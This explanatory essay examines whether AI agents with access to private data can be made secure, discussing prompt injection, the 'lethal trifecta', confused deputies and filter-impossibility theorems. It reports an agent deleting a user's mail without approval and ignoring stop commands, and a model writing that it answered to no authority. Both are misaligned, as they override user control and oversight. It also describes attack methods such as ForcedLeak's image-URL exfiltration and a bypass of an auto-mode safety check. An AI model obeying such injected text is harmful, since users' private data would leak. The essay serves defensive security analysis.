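# Can AI agents with access to private data be made secure, and what counts as secure enough?

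## What an AI agent can reach, and what perfect security would mean

An AI agent is a large language model with access to tools. Besides answering in text as a chatbot does, it can search a mailbox, open a web page, edit a file or send a message, and it works through the steps of a task without a person directing each one. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the parts of such a system: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

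Agents are useful roughly in proportion to what they can reach, and they can now reach a great deal. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search years of a Mac user's text messages, summarise group chats, and draft and send replies. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the user has to grant several system permissions, including Full Disk Access. OpenAI says the plugin reads messages only when a request calls for them. The other people in those conversations get no say. Email assistants are ordinary enough that *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (Egbon, 2026) presents one as a consumer tip, with a warning against letting it send messages without approval. Even a small errand can take a lot of access. In TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*, Meredith Whittaker, the president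 of the messaging service Signal, gives the example of booking a concert for a group of friends, which requires access to a browser, a payment card, a calendar and the user's messages.

Security experts disagree about whether AI agents with access to private data can be secure. Some think an agent cannot be secure with current language models if it has private data, reads text written by strangers and can send data out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Others rely on limits that ordinary software enforces, or on better models and automatic checks. The experts disagree partly about how agents process text and partly about what "secure" means.

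### One request, step by step

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words encoded as numbers, and produces more tokens. Conventional software handles everything else an agent does. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer prompt. This repeats until the model produces a final answer, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

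Suppose an assistant can read a user's inbox, browse the web and send replies. The user asks it to find an email from their accountant about a tax deadline, check the date on the tax office's website and reply.

1. The software builds the first prompt from the developer's instructions and the user's request. So far there is nothing in it that an outsider wrote.
2. The model requests a mailbox search, and six emails come back. Private data has now entered: anything the agent can read that the user would not want an outsider to have, which here might mean salary figures and, in an old message, a password. Untrusted content has entered at the same moment, because anybody who knows the address can write to it, and one of the six may come from a stranger.
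3. The model requests a web search and opens a page. More text arrives that neither the user nor the developer wrote.
4. The model writes the reply, and the software sends it.

The message in the last step obviously sends information out, but so does the web lookup before it. A web address can contain data, and whoever runs the site receives that data when the agent requests the page. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records an attack that used this method to make a model leak files a user had uploaded. So an agent that is only allowed to read the web can usually send data out too.

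By the last step, the developer's instructions, the user's request, six emails and a web page are all in one sequence. Markers show which piece is which, and developers train models to give some roles more weight than others. In the system Bolin describes, system text has the most weight, followed by developer, user and assistant text. But only the markers separate the pieces. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that nothing in the architecture keeps an instruction inside an email apart from an instruction by the user, because both pass through the same computation. Models also don't read the markers reliably. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers on models' internal states to detect which role a piece of text had for the model. When text was labeled as tool output but sounded like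 a user, it mostly registered as the user's.

A model that ignored every instruction in a tool result would be a bad assistant. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist malicious instructions, explains that tool results often contain instructions the agent needs, such as a notice to enter a confirmation code. If the accountant asks for a reference number in the subject line, the assistant should put it there. The model has to work out from the text alone which instructions serve the user's request.

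### What an attacker can do with an email

Prompt injection is an attack in which text in the model's input makes it act against the wishes of the user or developer. An attacker needs only the user's email address to try this on the inbox assistant. NIST's examples include an email assistant that forwards chosen messages to the attacker, and one that sends copies of the malicious email to all the user's contacts.

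This already happens outside the laboratory. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails containing hidden instructions for AI assistants alongside the usual deception for the human reader. The text doesn't have to look like an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 attack email that reads like a dull follow-up about staff restructuring. The email was meant to make ChatGPT send an employee's name and address to an outside site, and it worked in half of the test runs in which a user asked for research on the day's emails.

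Exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it, gets most of the attention, but NIST also lists attacks on integrity and availability. An assistant that gives the wrong tax deadline, or leaves one sender's emails out of every summary, may seriously harm its user without leaking any data.

OpenAI describes these attacks as combining a source, which is a way to influence the agent, with a sink, which is a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context. For the inbox assistant, the sources are incoming mail and web pages, and the sinks are sending mail and browsing. A boundary is a limit on what the agent can read, do or send, enforced by ordinary software rather than a model's judgement. For example, the mail software could let the assistant reply only to people the user has written to before. A stranger's email could not override that rule, however persuasive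 it was, but the rule would not catch a wrong date in a reply or restrict the web lookup.

The blast radius is the most damage an agent could do if it were fully under an attacker's command. To estimate it, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, tells designers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* to imagine the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct use of the agent's tools. With an unrestricted inbox assistant, the attacker could read the whole archive and write to anyone in the user's name. Many websites send password-reset links by email, so the attacker could also get into other accounts. An assistant that uses the same model but can see only the past week's mail, and can draft but not send, has a much smaller blast radius. The Australian Signals Directorate says that an agent's privileges directly determine how much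 risk it can introduce, and cites an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of excessive privileges.

Assessing any of this requires a threat model, which defines who the attacker is, what they can do and what the defender wants to protect. Schneider, in a textbook treatment of computer security, insists that this come before the design of any defence, since the defender otherwise risks preparing for the wrong adversary. For the inbox assistant, a reasonable threat model includes a stranger who can send any number of emails and publish any web page, but cannot log in as the user or tamper with the provider's servers. The defender wants to protect the mail and the power to send in the user's name. A coding agent needs a different threat model. A lecture at UT Austin lists its assets as unsaved work, source code and its history, secrets, external accounts, and time and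 budget.

### The user, the model and the outsider

An email from a stranger is only one possible source of harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, names three sources in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026).

One risk is that the user, through malice or carelessness, tells the agent to do something damaging, such as skipping an annoying check.

Another is the model, which may take a harmful action that neither the user nor an attacker asked for. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to suggest what to delete but to wait for her approval. It started deleting anyway and continued despite repeated commands to stop. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she reported having to terminate it on the computer that hosted it. Willison (2026) reproduced her explanation.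 The procedure had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing it with a shorter version to save space, and her instruction was lost.

The outside attacker is the remaining source, and this category covers conventional break-ins as well as prompt injection.

The categories overlap in practice. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like a routine request for help, and the employee gave it to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt's setup steps included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The attack came from an outsider, but the instruction came from the user, so a check on whether the user had asked for the action would have passed. This is a good argument for boundaries. Anthropic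 observes that if credentials never enter the environment where the agent runs, they can't be exfiltrated from it, whether the cause is a user, a model or an attacker. A defence that depends on spotting bad intent has to handle each source separately.

### Secure against what?

Testing alone cannot show that a system is secure, because observation can establish that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. Herley (2016) calls this an asymmetry in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. If an inbox assistant withstands ten thousand hostile emails, we know only that it withstood those emails. Any stronger conclusion requires a proof, which requires an exact statement of what is supposed to be impossible. McLean (1987) thought this statement was the hard part, because proofs about security are no harder in themselves than other proofs about programs, but the concept of security is harder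 to define.

The best-known case of perfect security is the one-time pad, a cipher that the mathematician Claude Shannon analysed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). The message *m* is a string of *n* bits, and the key *k* is a random string of the same length. The sender transmits *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ compares the two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. The recipient, who has the same key, computes *c* ⊕ *k* to recover *m*.

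Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts *c*. For every possible message *m* of *n* bits, exactly one key, *m* ⊕ *c*, would have turned it into *c*. All keys are equally likely, so every message had the same chance, 1 in 2ⁿ, of producing this ciphertext. So P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*), which means the interception does not change the eavesdropper's best guess about the content. More computing power does not help, because the ciphertext holds no information about the content beyond its length.

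The proof holds only if the key is random, secret, at least as long as the message and never reused. If a sender uses one key for two messages, the eavesdropper can combine the two ciphertexts to cancel out the key, leaving *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂, which reveals a lot about both messages. These conditions are hard to meet because, as the University of Washington lecture notes *Realization of Perfect Secrecy* point out, the parties must first securely exchange a key as long as all the messages they will later send.

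Even when every condition holds, the guarantee protects only against an eavesdropper who sees the ciphertext, not against someone who alters the message in transit or reads it on the recipient's screen. In Sataua's report, the security expert Paul Walsh raises this kind of objection to the ChatGPT messages plugin. The plugin leaves Apple's encryption intact but reads the messages on the Mac, where they are already decrypted.

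Proofs about software have the same limits. Researchers proved that seL4, a small operating-system core, lets information flow through its storage channels only where the security policy permits. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, recounts how Spectre, a leak through the processor hardware, violated the verified property five years later. The proof had assumed a machine that did not leak in this way.

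So when somebody calls an agent secure, or says that no agent can be, they may have any of three claims in mind.

**Perfect security can mean that no attack of a given class can succeed.** The one-time pad meets this standard for eavesdropping. OpenAI presents its link safeguard for agents as a defence against one class of attack, leaking data through web addresses, and says that it does not make browsing safe in every sense. Such claims can be proved under stated assumptions, and a single counterexample refutes them.

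Perfect security could mean that no attack at all can succeed, including attacks that use stolen laptops, bribed employees, processor flaws or methods nobody has invented yet. No email program meets that standard, with or without AI, so it is no use for deciding whether to deploy an agent.

**No harm can occur.** This standard is stronger still, because it also rules out accidents. Yue's agent would have failed it even without an attacker.

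The dispute over agents is about whether they can be guaranteed secure against one class of attack, roughly those in which a stranger who controls only some of the text an agent reads makes it leak private data or act against its user. The agent must also remain useful, so blocking an inbox assistant from opening email would not be an acceptable way to protect it from malicious messages. People who think agents are insecure by construction deny that anyone can give such a guarantee with current models. Defenders of boundaries think it is possible for particular leaks and actions. Those who rely on better models mostly do without a guarantee and argue that the residual risk, the risk left after all the defences, is small.

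A security guarantee could show either that the model never follows an injected instruction or that no serious damage results when it does. David C suspects that the first may never be achievable, because there is no distinction between data and instructions inside a language model, and advises designers to work on limiting the damage.

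## The view that these agents are insecure by construction

Some security experts think that nothing inside current language models separates data from instructions, so every current agent that reads strangers' emails and has access to private data has a flaw that better prompt wording won't remove. Willison named prompt injection in September 2022 and argued that same month that more AI could not solve it. Experts have held this view through several generations of models. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

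### The lethal trifecta as an argument

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out. He writes that an attacker can "easily trick" an agent with all three into fetching private data and handing it over.

1. Language models follow instructions in the text they read. This is what makes them useful.
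2. They cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are reading, because the software joins everything into one sequence of tokens.
3. So when a stranger's text reaches a model, there is some chance that the model will do what the text asks.
4. If the text asks for private data, and the agent can both read the data and send it out, the agent has the means to comply.
5. A stranger can therefore make such an agent leak private data.

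Hardly anyone disputes the first step, and the experiments by Ye and colleagues support the second. An essay that Willison quoted in October 2025 extends the second step. It argues that attackers can copy any separator developers invent, because the separator is itself text, and that if developers tell the model to rank some instructions above others, attackers can claim the higher rank. This slightly overstates the problem, because developers can reserve special markers that outside text cannot reproduce. But a genuine marker helps only if the model relies on it, and Ye and colleagues found that models often don't.

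The argument also assumes, without saying so, that nothing outside the model stops the transfer. Willison would accept this. He says that vendors promptly fixed almost all the leaks on his list of seventeen reports, which starts with ChatGPT in April 2023, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. So when he calls a product "insecure by design", as he did a connector from the software company Atlassian, he means that its combination of capabilities is insecure, not that no one could build a safe product around a language model.

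Willison worries most about people who assemble the combination themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging tools into models, encourages users to mix tools from different sources. Someone might connect a mail tool from one company and a web tool from another, and neither company can see the whole setup. A single tool can also supply the whole combination, as GitHub's official connector did. It let an agent read the user's private projects, publish proposed changes, and read issues, which anybody can file on a public project. Willison recounts that in May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner filed an issue that made an agent publish the names of private projects when the user had only asked it to look at the issues.

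### ForcedLeak

A case from September 2025 shows all three conditions in a large commercial product. Sasi Levi and the security firm Noma Security found a flaw they named ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for running AI agents on customer records.

The untrusted content came in through a web form that businesses using Salesforce can put on their websites for prospective buyers. Each entry becomes a "lead" in the sales database. Anyone can fill in the form, so anyone can write text that the agent will later read. The private data was the rest of the database, including other people's email addresses. The way to send that data out was an image in the agent's answer. The browser requests the image from a web address, and that address can contain data, just as it can when an agent looks up a page.

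A salesperson only had to ask the agent about the new lead. The agent collected the leads' email addresses and put them in an image's URL, and the request for the image sent them to the researchers' server.

Salesforce had foreseen the last step and allowed browsers to load images only from approved sites. But one of the approved domains had expired, and the researchers registered it. Salesforce corrected the list, then blocked its agents from producing links to untrusted sites.

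Both repairs blocked the route by which data could leave, but neither changed how the model reads a form entry. If someone finds another route, the same kind of text in the same form will presumably work again, which fits Willison's argument well. However, the leak depended on a stale entry in a list, the sort of mistake people can find and correct. ForcedLeak was also a demonstration by researchers, not a theft.

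### Commands, data and the confused deputy

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. A website that looks up customers might take the name a visitor types and insert it into a prewritten command. If the visitor types a fragment of a command instead of a name, the database carries it out, and the visitor may be able to read or change everything in the database.

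The solution is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and supplies the name separately. The database parses the command without using the name, then treats the name only as a value to look up. Whatever the visitor types, the database just searches for a customer with that name.

David C argues that this cure works because a database handles commands, which it carries out, differently from data, which it stores or uses. Cures for other flaws in which data ends up running as code work for the same reason. Some ARM processors, for example, tag areas of memory with their purpose and enforce the separation in hardware. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and a stranger's email contributes to that prediction in the same way as the user's request, so there is no separate place to put the email. If a recruiter's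 system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it, the request and the instruction are both text that comes before the answer.

Developers can train a model to prefer the recruiter's instructions, mark the CV as data, or scan it for suspicious phrases. David C expects some of these measures to make attacks harder. But he says they all try to "overlay" a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one.

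David C also calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, though he mostly agrees with Willison. Both think the fault is the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. David C worries that engineers who know SQL injection well will hear the word "injection" and look for the equivalent of a parameterised query. He would rather they thought of a language model as a confused deputy.

A program is a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges induces it to use its privileges on their behalf. Suppose a shared computer has a compiler, a program that translates source code, which may write to the billing records so that it can charge for its use. A user who has no right to change those records asks the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file. The operating system allows this because the compiler may write to that file, and the output replaces the billing records. The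 user did not have to break in or steal a password, because the compiler used its own authority to carry out the request.

Programmers can fix this by making the compiler use the customer's authority for the customer's requests, so that the operating system refuses any the customer isn't authorized to make. The fix requires the program to keep track of who asked for what. An inbox assistant acts with the user's authority while it reads a stranger's email, and it loses track of who asked if it treats the stranger's instruction as the user's own. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

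Software around the model can still identify who sent the email. David C cites a rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This applies the classical fix to the whole agent instead of to each request. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* quotes the admission that the rule would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

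SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites. The Record lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that decade. Those breaches happened because many organisations had not applied a known fix. David C fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their software, and prompt injection has no known fix. He says there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix it as thoroughly as SQL injection, though this is an expert judgement and has not been proven.

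### Why 99% is a failing grade

Willison (2025) rejects the premise that no security measure is perfect, which is usually cited in reply to argue that a defence that works 99% of the time is worth having. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection completely when applied correctly. If he makes a mistake in applying them and someone reports it, he can fix it and restore full protection. If they were only 99% effective, he argues, nothing people do online that involves an SQL database would be safe.

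Willison is asking only for a complete defence against one class of attack, as the one-time pad is against eavesdroppers. He is right that software engineers have achieved this before. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, although they do nothing about a stolen password or a bribed administrator.

His second reason is that these agents face deliberate attackers. In September 2025 *The Economist* suggested that AI engineers should learn from Victorian bridge builders, who built in spare strength because they could not trust their iron. Willison, in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, mostly agrees that software built on language models needs tolerances and redundancy, but he makes an exception for security. If an attack has a 1% chance of getting through, he writes, "an adversarial attacker will find that attack". Spare strength protects a bridge because the flaws in its iron are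 scattered by chance, whereas an attacker looks for the weak spot and concentrates on it.

If each attack attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.01, an attacker who sends a hundred emails, which costs almost nothing, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Sending five hundred raises the chance to more than 99%.

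Real attempts are not independent. A model may resist one kind of attack every time, so that a thousand copies work no better than one. But an attacker who finds a version that works can send it to everyone who uses the same product. Attempts against protective filters are not independent either. Vendors advertise that their filters catch "95% of attacks", a figure that Willison also calls a failing grade. The figure describes only the attacks in the vendor's test, and attackers will use the 5% that get through.

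David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so a defender who watches for failed tool calls might notice the attack early. Such monitoring helps less with a product that anyone can buy, because attackers can practise on their own accounts.

How much a 1% failure rate matters also depends on how much harm one failure does. A spam filter that misses one message in a hundred is good, because one unwanted advertisement does little harm. But if an assistant can read password-reset emails, a single successful attack may be enough for the user to lose an account. The 99% argument is strongest where the damage is severe and irreversible. Willison's own advice from June 2026 covers roughly these cases. He would not recommend deploying a system in which prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

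### How far the argument reaches

The trifecta argument applies only to agents with all three capabilities, and a whole family of defences relies on this. It also covers only leaks, and an agent that cannot send data out can still do other kinds of damage. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word alter a new document and copy the instructions into it, so that the new document could pass them on. The attack did not need to send any data out. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before publication, and Willison reported that no mitigation yet covered the whole class of attack. David C's broader diagnosis does cover this attack, because a confusable deputy can misuse whatever tools it has.

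The argument is also limited to current language models. Its second step describes how they take in text, and a future design might give each token a label that outsiders cannot forge and the model always follows. Willison's reasoning does not rule this out, because it rests on how present models work and on a long record of successful attacks, not on a formal proof that no model could do better.

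Saying that an agent "can be tricked" leaves open how often, which might be every second attempt or one in a million. Willison wrote in 2025 that there was "a very good chance" of a model obeying a malicious web page, which was fair for many models of the time. A year later he had seen contrary evidence from a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from an email assistant built on OpenClaw and running Claude Opus 4.6. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all of them failed. Willison took this as a sign that the laboratories' training was making such attacks much harder, but added that it guaranteed nothing about a more sophisticated attacker.

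Both halves of that seem right. If the 6,000 emails had been independent random samples of the attacks that matter, zero successes would put the true success rate per attempt below about 1 in 2,000, with 95% confidence. But the emails included only attacks that those particular people thought of trying. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that a few weeks later, in July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days.

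*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Nassi, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that there is no single attack success rate. It reports trials on nine agents already in use, including OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google Assistant, with 30 trials for each. A plain injected command succeeded in at most 3% of trials, while a different style of attack succeeded in 43% to 83%. Someone who tested only the plain command would have thought these agents were close to safe. Each rate describes one agent facing one kind of attack, so a low rate for familiar attacks doesn't limit how often a new one could succeed. This supports Willison's distrust of percentages. It doesn't show that every agent is vulnerable to some undiscovered attack that would succeed 43% of the time, and a defender may find a new attack first and train against it.

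### The disaster that had not happened

If agents are so easy to steal from, one would expect some large thefts, and Willison has expected them for some time. In an August 2025 podcast, he predicted a major breach within six months. The next month he told *The Economist* that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this", and he worried that people would not take the risk seriously until that happened.

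In January 2026, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison forecast a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within the year. The name comes from an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on how organisations drift into unsafe habits because nothing has gone wrong yet, as happened before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986. Willison included himself among the people who run coding agents with almost unlimited access to their computers and feel a little safer each time nothing breaks. He also admitted that he makes this prediction every six months and that it has not yet come true.

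It's hard to know how much to conclude from this. Criminals may have had easier targets. Vendors repaired most of the flaws that researchers reported, and agents with broad access to private data were still fairly new. Improved training may deserve some of the credit, or, as Rehberger's essay would suggest, people may just have been lucky. A forecast that keeps failing should lower estimates of how soon a disaster will come, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one is possible, which is the only question the trifecta argument addresses.

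The most direct challenge to Willison's position so far came in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would review the coding agent's actions by default, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models running in this mode, and none succeeded. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta".

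Willison replied in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that he would love to believe it, but wanted more independent confirmation. He would "dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of this year" about the disaster. He could not see how any version of the check would stop a malicious software package whose ordinary-looking test instructions lead the agent to run code that steals data. He planned to put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

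Less than three weeks later, Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Willison agreed with Rehberger that where an attacker might take an interest, the only safe way to run an agent is in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. On 30 August he added a correction after a reader pointed out that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction. It took an ordinary-looking action in an environment the attacker had prepared.

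Willison's first two steps are about models following the wrong person's instructions, but a model that always correctly identified the source of its instructions would still have run the code in Rehberger's attack. So solving the problem that Willison and David C describe would not be enough to make a coding agent safe, and their case for limiting what agents can access does not depend entirely on their account of how models process text.

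In September, Willison highlighted an OpenAI report of a model that, during training, added instructions to a summary of its own work, saying that it answered to no corporation or government. OpenAI saw no resulting change in behaviour, but the case shows that stray instructions in a prompt can come from the model itself as well as from outsiders. By November he was writing mainly about how much coding agents had improved. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.5, released a year earlier, as the first model that generally did the right thing by default when he used it in Claude Code. People are also tempted to give agents that good more access.

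### Whittaker's objection to the access itself

Meredith Whittaker would object to these agents even if Anthropic's results held up and someone solved prompt injection, because her argument does not depend on there being an attacker.

Whittaker made this argument at the SXSW conference in March 2025, using the example of an agent that books a concert. She said the agent would have to work across the whole system with "something that looks like root permission", the highest level of access on a computer (TechCrunch, quoted in Axbom 2025). It would also read each application's data "probably in the clear", meaning without encryption. According to dev.ua, she added that a model powerful enough for the job would almost certainly run on a company's servers rather than the user's device. She compared the separation between applications and the operating system to the blood-brain barrier, and said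 that agents threaten to break it down.

Operating systems, especially on phones, limit how far one application can read another's data. A calendar app, for example, has no reason to read a user's Signal messages. Signal's encryption protects those messages as they travel between devices, and the limits on other software help keep them private once they arrive. An agent with access to everything bypasses those limits by design, with the user's permission, and combines data that used to be kept separate. Signal can then no longer promise that a conversation stays between the people in it, however good its encryption is. The ChatGPT plugin for text messages works in much this way.

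In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a December 2025 talk for Signal, Tiwari and Whittaker extend the point from single agents to the companies that build them into operating systems and browsers. An operating system used to be a fairly neutral manager of the computer's resources. They argue that an operating system with an agent inside pursues its own goals, and that the company that develops it has final control, ahead of the user and application developers. One of their examples is Microsoft's Recall, which keeps what they call a "photographic memory" of everything the user does.

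The claim about company servers is the part most likely to become outdated. In November 2026 Willison was running an open model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop, and an agent that works entirely on the user's own device would not have to send the user's messages to anyone. The best models people can run at home are still weaker than those companies host, so for now a local agent is less capable. The rest of the objection also applies to local agents, because an agent with access to every application still combines data that the applications kept separate, and anyone who gains control of it gets all of that data at once.

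How serious this is depends on how much access the agent needs. An agent that sees one work calendar hardly raises the problem. Whittaker's concert example works because such a small errand requires so much access. Users can decide that the convenience is worth it to them, but they are also deciding for everyone who writes to them. Tiwari and Whittaker want application developers to have a say as well. In the outline of their talk on Calendify, they call for "developer agency", finer control for users, and much more openness about what these systems do.

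## What the impossibility proofs establish

Several groups have tried to go further than Willison and David C by proving that a complete defence is impossible. Two papers make especially broad claims. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter in front of a model cannot have three desirable properties at once. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that an agent will always either fall for some false claims or reject some true ones. Both papers' core mathematics is sound, but its implications for an inbox assistant depend on definitions that are narrower than the titles suggest.

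### A filter in front of the model

Suppose the inbox assistant's software passes each email through a filter that rewrites suspicious passages before the model reads them. Bhatt and colleagues call such a filter a wrapper and treat it as a function *D* that replaces each prompt *x* with a prompt *D*(*x*).

They also assume that every prompt has a danger score *f*(*x*), which measures how far the model's response strays from acceptable behaviour. The developer picks a threshold τ. A prompt is safe if its score is below τ and unsafe if its score is above τ. An ideal filter would have these properties:

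- It is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites. A tiny change to an email never causes a sudden jump in what the model receives.
- It preserves utility, meaning that *D*(*x*) = *x* for every safe prompt. Harmless emails arrive untouched.
- It is complete, meaning that *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for every prompt. Whatever goes in, something safe comes out.

The theorem is that no filter has all three, provided that the danger score is continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, or all in one piece. (The space must also be Hausdorff, a mild condition under which any two different points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap.)

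A small example shows most of the argument. Suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's danger score is the number itself, so *f*(*x*) = *x*, and the threshold is 0.5. A filter *D* that preserves utility must leave every number below 0.5 unchanged. So as the inputs approach 0.5 through 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on, the outputs approach 0.5 too. If *D* is continuous, *D*(0.5) must therefore be 0.5. That output has a danger score of 0.5, which is not below the threshold, so the filter is not complete.

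The general proof has the same shape:

1. Call a prompt fixed if the filter leaves it unchanged. If fixed prompts close in on some prompt *z*, continuity means that *z* is fixed as well.
2. Every safe prompt is fixed, so any prompt that safe prompts close in on is fixed too.
3. At least one such prompt is not itself safe. Otherwise the safe region would contain all of its own edge. Because *f* is continuous, the region also contains a small neighbourhood around each of its members. A region with both features is cut off from everything else, and a connected space has no such region except the empty one and the whole space.
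4. Call this prompt *z*. Its score cannot be above τ, because prompts with scores below τ close in on it, and cannot be below τ, because it isn't safe. So *f*(*z*) = τ, and the filter passes *z* through unchanged.

Bhatt and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Giving up any one property makes the other two possible. In the example, a filter that sends every number from 0.5 upwards to 0 is complete and preserves utility, but it is not continuous, because it jumps at 0.5. On the web page for *The Defense Trilemma*, the researchers describe this option as equivalent to a blocklist. A filter that replaces every prompt with the same safe one is continuous and complete, but it does not preserve utility, because the assistant gives everybody the same reply.

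### How bad is a failure at the threshold?

The basic theorem allows a very good filter. In the example, *D* could leave everything up to 0.5 unchanged and send each larger *x* to 1 − *x*, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1. This filter is continuous, leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and makes every unsafe prompt safe. It fails only at 0.5, on a prompt that wasn't unsafe.

The developer also chooses the threshold. If real harm starts at 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 leaves room for error, and a prompt that stays at 0.5 causes no harm. Bhatt and colleagues agree that the theorem is "true but harmless" if behaviour at the threshold is benign, and they recommend choosing a threshold at which the model politely refuses.

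There are also stronger results, which need stronger assumptions. Suppose the danger score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, and the filter never leaves two prompts more than *K* times as far apart as they were. Then a prompt at distance δ from the stuck prompt still has a score of at least τ − *LK*δ after filtering. In the example, *L* and *K* are both 1, so no such filter can bring a score of 0.51 below 0.49. Prompts just above the threshold end up just below it at best, which is a concern because any real danger score would be a rough estimate.

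The most worrying result is that a whole region of prompts can stay strictly above the danger threshold after filtering. The filter can lower the score of a prompt at distance δ from the stuck one by at most ℓ(*K* + 1)δ, where ℓ is the fastest rate at which danger changes along the moves the filter makes. The region exists if danger rises faster than that in some direction, which requires a much steeper rise than along the filter's own moves. If the filter moves prompts in the direction danger falls fastest, the theorem doesn't predict any such region.

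Bhatt and colleagues tested their theorem on prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they placed on a grid according to how indirectly each prompt asked for something harmful and how much authority it invoked. They then simulated filters that move a prompt from one of the 82 filled cells to another position. One filter moved prompts almost sideways, at 89.5 degrees to the direction in which danger fell fastest. The theorem predicted that 3 cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. Another filter, the one a developer would want, could move a prompt up to eight grid steps to reach safety, and it left no cell unsafe. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because that filter was not continuous.

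Continuity also may not make sense for text, because a prompt is a string of tokens and there is no string halfway between two neighbouring ones. Bhatt and colleagues answer that any finite set of observed scores can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space, where the theorem holds. That is true, but the stuck point might not correspond to any text a person could send.

Their separate result for finite sets avoids this problem. A filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. If it turns an unsafe prompt *u* into a safe prompt *s*, then *u* and *s* both come out as *s*, because the filter leaves *s* unchanged.

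If the filter strips an attack out of an email, the model receives what it would have received had the attacker sent only the harmless part. Bhatt and colleagues say themselves that such a defence works by losing this information, so the loss is hardly an objection to filtering. Anyone who wants a record of attacks has to make it before the filter runs.

### Defences outside the trilemma

The paper lists several measures that its theorem doesn't cover: training the model to behave better, changing its architecture, filtering its output, combining several defences, and having a person review what it does. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that either passes an email or blocks it, because such a filter jumps at the point where its decision changes and so isn't continuous.

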